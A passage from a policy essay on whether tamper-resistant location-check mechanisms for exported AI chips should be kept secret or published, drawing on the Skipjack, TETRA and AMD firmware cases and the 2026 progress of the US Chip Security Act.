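Secrecy would cause only part of this delay. If American companies had never built a mechanism, a treaty would have to wait just as long for chips with a new one. Starting with a secret design forfeits at most the head start that an open design would have given, and a maker can recover some of that by developing an open version while it sells the secret one.

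An add-on guarantee processor would be quicker. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting one into a spare server slot or using it to replace the network interface controller, which connects the AI chip to other machines. Firmware would be quicker still, and some runs on parts from other manufacturers, so the AI chip's designer might not have to help. However, auditors would find firmware harder to verify on a proprietary chip than on a processor built for inspection.

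### Clipper and Skipjack

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. It would encrypt phone calls but let investigators with legal authority decrypt them, because two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. The chip used a cipher called Skipjack, which the NSA had designed and classified, partly to stop companies from building compatible devices that lacked government access.

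The administration let five outside experts study Skipjack in confidence. In July 1993 they reported that they saw no significant risk of a shortcut attack, and that the cipher's strength did not depend on its secrecy. Their report did little for sales, because critics objected mainly to the government's openly acknowledged access to the keys. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the encryption while defeating that access. The project had effectively ended by 1996.

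The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998 because the Defense Department used it in security cards and wanted companies to be able to make compatible products, including software. Outsiders found no backdoor. Within months, Biham, Shamir and their colleague Alex Biryukov found an attack on a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds, or scrambling steps. Nobody has publicly broken the full cipher, but cryptographers usually want a wider safety margin than one round.

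Few people adopted Skipjack after its release. Its 80-bit key was starting to look short, and NIST was already running an open contest for a new standard, which produced the AES cipher. The release supported the five reviewers' judgment, but by then there were better ciphers with no history of secrecy. A location check that the US opened late could also attract few users if China had developed its own by then.

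### The TETRA radio algorithms

Police forces, emergency services and some industrial companies use TETRA radios. ETSI, a European standards body, published the TETRA standard in the mid-1990s but disclosed its encryption algorithms only under confidentiality agreements. The algorithms stayed secret for more than 25 years, until three researchers at the Dutch company Midnight Blue recovered them from a radio they had bought.

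In July 2023 the researchers disclosed that TEA1, an algorithm for commercial users and export, reduced its 80-bit key to an effective 32 bits. This cut the number of keys an attacker had to try by a factor of 2⁴⁸, about 280 trillion, so an ordinary laptop could finish the search in about a minute. Midnight Blue called the weakness a backdoor. ETSI rejected that word and said export controls had determined the algorithm's strength.

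In November 2023 ETSI announced that it would publish all the algorithms, including newer ones. The outsiders had forced this decision, and because they had already published the older algorithms, the official release gave attackers little they could not find elsewhere. It also let researchers examine the newer algorithms before they had been in radios for decades.

It is hard to tell whether trust recovered. Users had already bought their radios and couldn't replace them quickly, so their continued use is weak evidence of trust. Manufacturers could fix some of the flaws with firmware updates, but users of TEA1 had to switch to another algorithm or add a separate layer of encryption. In 2025 Midnight Blue reported serious weaknesses in one such added layer, whose design had stayed secret even after the main algorithms were opened.

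TETRA is a warning for chip makers because its late disclosure revealed a deliberate weakness. If a location check contained such a weakness, publishing the design years later would confirm China's suspicions, so the maker would have a strong reason to break its promise to publish.

### AMD's secure-virtualisation firmware

AMD introduced Secure Encrypted Virtualization, its version of confidential computing, in its server processors in 2017. A small security processor inside the main chip manages the encryption keys, and AMD kept that processor's firmware closed for six years.

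Customers had good reason to want to inspect the firmware, since they relied on it to keep cloud companies out of their data. AMD first used controlled disclosure, giving Google's security teams access to the source code. In 2022 those teams published a review of the flaws they had found and AMD had fixed. AMD put the source code online in August 2023, saying it wanted more transparency for the security industry.

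The release did not expose a backdoor. In August 2024 AMD announced fixes for three firmware flaws reported by an independent researcher, who may not have needed the published code to find them. Because AMD could distribute the fixes as updates, this is the easiest of the three cases to imitate. However, the processor's circuits remained closed, and it still accepted only firmware that AMD had signed, so customers could not install their own versions.

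Adoption is weak evidence here too, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft were already offering or testing services based on the technology. The later physical attacks on server protections showed that readable firmware does not make up for weak hardware.

All three owners were still able to publish after waiting. Skipjack took five years to open, AMD's firmware six and TETRA's algorithms almost thirty. But they released ciphers or code, and none had to reveal the position of sensors in chips that smugglers were attacking. The cases also leave out designs that have stayed closed, some perhaps because their owners decided that opening them had too many drawbacks. The three cases are better evidence that owners can deal with licences and patching than that a rival state will accept the published design.

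### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers are about to influence which of these paths chip makers take. The Chip Security Act would require security mechanisms for exported advanced AI chips. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

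Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual defence bill, along with two other bills that restrict China's access to chips and chip-making equipment. In July, Beijing objected that such curbs threatened global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke 2026) compares the two versions.

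On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills. As of 5 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was not yet law. Leaders expected to release the final defence bill within days, and both chambers and the president would then have to approve it.

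Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act's chances look good, though its passage is not certain. Last year Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to have another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence bill.

The final text may differ from earlier versions. The most detailed recent version is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Huizenga offered for the House defence bill on 28 June. It would give the Commerce Department 210 days to recommend mechanisms to Congress and a year to require them. If the president signed a text with these deadlines this month, the recommendations would be due in July 2027 and the requirement in December 2027. The department would then have until December 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more years to require them.

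The June text leaves the department a wide choice of methods. A company could comply through regular inspections, signed statements that all its chips are accounted for, ping-based location checks or another method the department accepts. The text does not direct the department to demand kill switches, location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or any mechanism that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity. The earliest mechanisms would therefore probably rely on inspections, paperwork, software and firmware, which a maker can open or replace far more easily than circuits.

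The department would have to consult the public, academics and specialists in hardware security, and take account of their comments so that the mechanisms follow "best practices in security". The text does not define those practices. The department could consult all these people without showing any of them a design, and no clause requires an independent laboratory to test one.

The provisions on secrecy are more specific:

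- Reports to Congress must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, where the department could put the details of tamper sensors.
- When the department studies stronger mechanisms, it may support research on sharing information about them "while protecting confidential intellectual property".
- The department may require chip designers to give it essential information about their mechanisms for its records.
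- The text applies the confidentiality provision of the main export-control law, the Export Control Reform Act. This generally keeps licence and enforcement information from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest.

The text neither requires companies to publish a design nor forbids them from doing so. It sets no date by which secret details must be disclosed and no procedure for showing them to a foreign government. Its requirements also don't cover chips in the US. A treaty would need the mechanism in American data centres too, so their operators would have to install it later.

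One clause lets the department require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. Although the clause doesn't mention openness, the department could use it to approve an inspectable version for data centres that a treaty might one day cover, and a version with hidden parts for smuggling hubs.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, focuses mainly on the version the House committee approved in March and objects that it gives the department too much time. The original bill of May 2025 allowed 180 days for the first mechanisms, half the time the later versions allow. Rehman, who writes as a concerned outsider without legal training, also points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones. Inspecting at random times would help catch smugglers without keeping any design secret.

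Rehman would also make the department's records of chip locations compulsory, since treaty inspectors could use them later. The June text keeps the records optional and is softer than the March text in other places. The March text required the department's final rule to include a duty to report suspected diversion or tampering, but the June text only permits the department to include one.

### What the industry says it can do

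The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Representative Foster's November account contradicts this, since it says Nvidia privately considered tracking feasible. But he said the company had never put that view in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

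Foster co-sponsors the bill, so he has an interest in making it look practical. Still, his account fits Nvidia's decision later that month to require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence. If Nvidia can meet the first requirements with the chips it already makes, Congress can have quick enforcement and still be able to change the mechanism later.

The association's complaint that the mechanisms are untested is more convincing. Companies could answer it by letting outsiders test the mechanisms, but they would have to disclose more than the June text requires. Nvidia has also warned that kill switches and backdoors would help hackers. The June text partly addresses this by requiring the department to examine whether each stronger mechanism could introduce new vulnerabilities.

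### Choices that keep a later release possible

A maker that keeps its design secret for now can still prepare to open it later. The preparations differ mainly in how much they would help smugglers.

**A separable module.** The maker could use a separate guarantee processor that contains no suppliers' secrets and publish its design later. However, an owner may find a separate part easier to disconnect, which would weaken enforcement. If this halved the $1,000 cost of defeating each chip in the earlier invented example, a smuggler with 10,000 chips would make $94 million instead of $89 million. A stronger enclosure around both parts could reverse this effect but would cost more. In future chips, putting the processor in a distinct block on the same die would avoid much of the problem.

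**Security claims that hold after disclosure.** The maker could give its testers the full drawings and claim only the level of protection that survives their attacks. In the scoring example, it would advertise 24 points, even though the secret layout currently raises the score to 29. This would not weaken enforcement, because the maker could keep hiding the layout. But the maker would have to pay to strengthen the barrier if the lower score were inadequate. The June text would already require the Commerce Department to estimate the cost of defeating a mechanism on a large scale. The department could ask for one estimate with the drawings and another without them, and the difference would show Congress how much it was relying on secrecy.

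**Documented design reasons.** Engineers could write down why they chose each circuit and sensor setting while they still remember, which might spare the design the long suspicion that DES attracted. The maker could publish a hash of the file when the chip goes on sale, to prove later that nobody had rewritten it. Someone who stole the file could learn which attacks the sensors miss, which would weaken enforcement, so the maker would have to guard it at least as closely as the layout.

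**A set release date.** A maker could promise to publish the hidden parts five years after a generation first goes on sale. On the earlier assumptions about sales and use, nearly all of those chips would have retired by then. Chinese owners may keep theirs for longer, but the resale value would have fallen. Suppose the premium on a smuggled chip had dropped from $10,000 to $3,000, while defeating the mechanism on each chip still cost $1,000 and learning to defeat the published design cost $1 million. A smuggler would then need 500 chips to break even, compared with 112 when the chips were new. An earlier date would be more useful to a treaty but would leave more of the chips' use exposed: a third of it, if publication came after three years.

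China would have little reason to believe a promise that the maker or the US government could withdraw. The maker could deposit the files with an organisation in a neutral country, under instructions to release them on the agreed date, but the US might object to sending the hidden layout abroad so early. A deposit in the US would be easier to approve, but its release would also be easier to block. In either case, the published hash would let China check that the files it received were the ones the maker had deposited, though it would still have to check the chips themselves.
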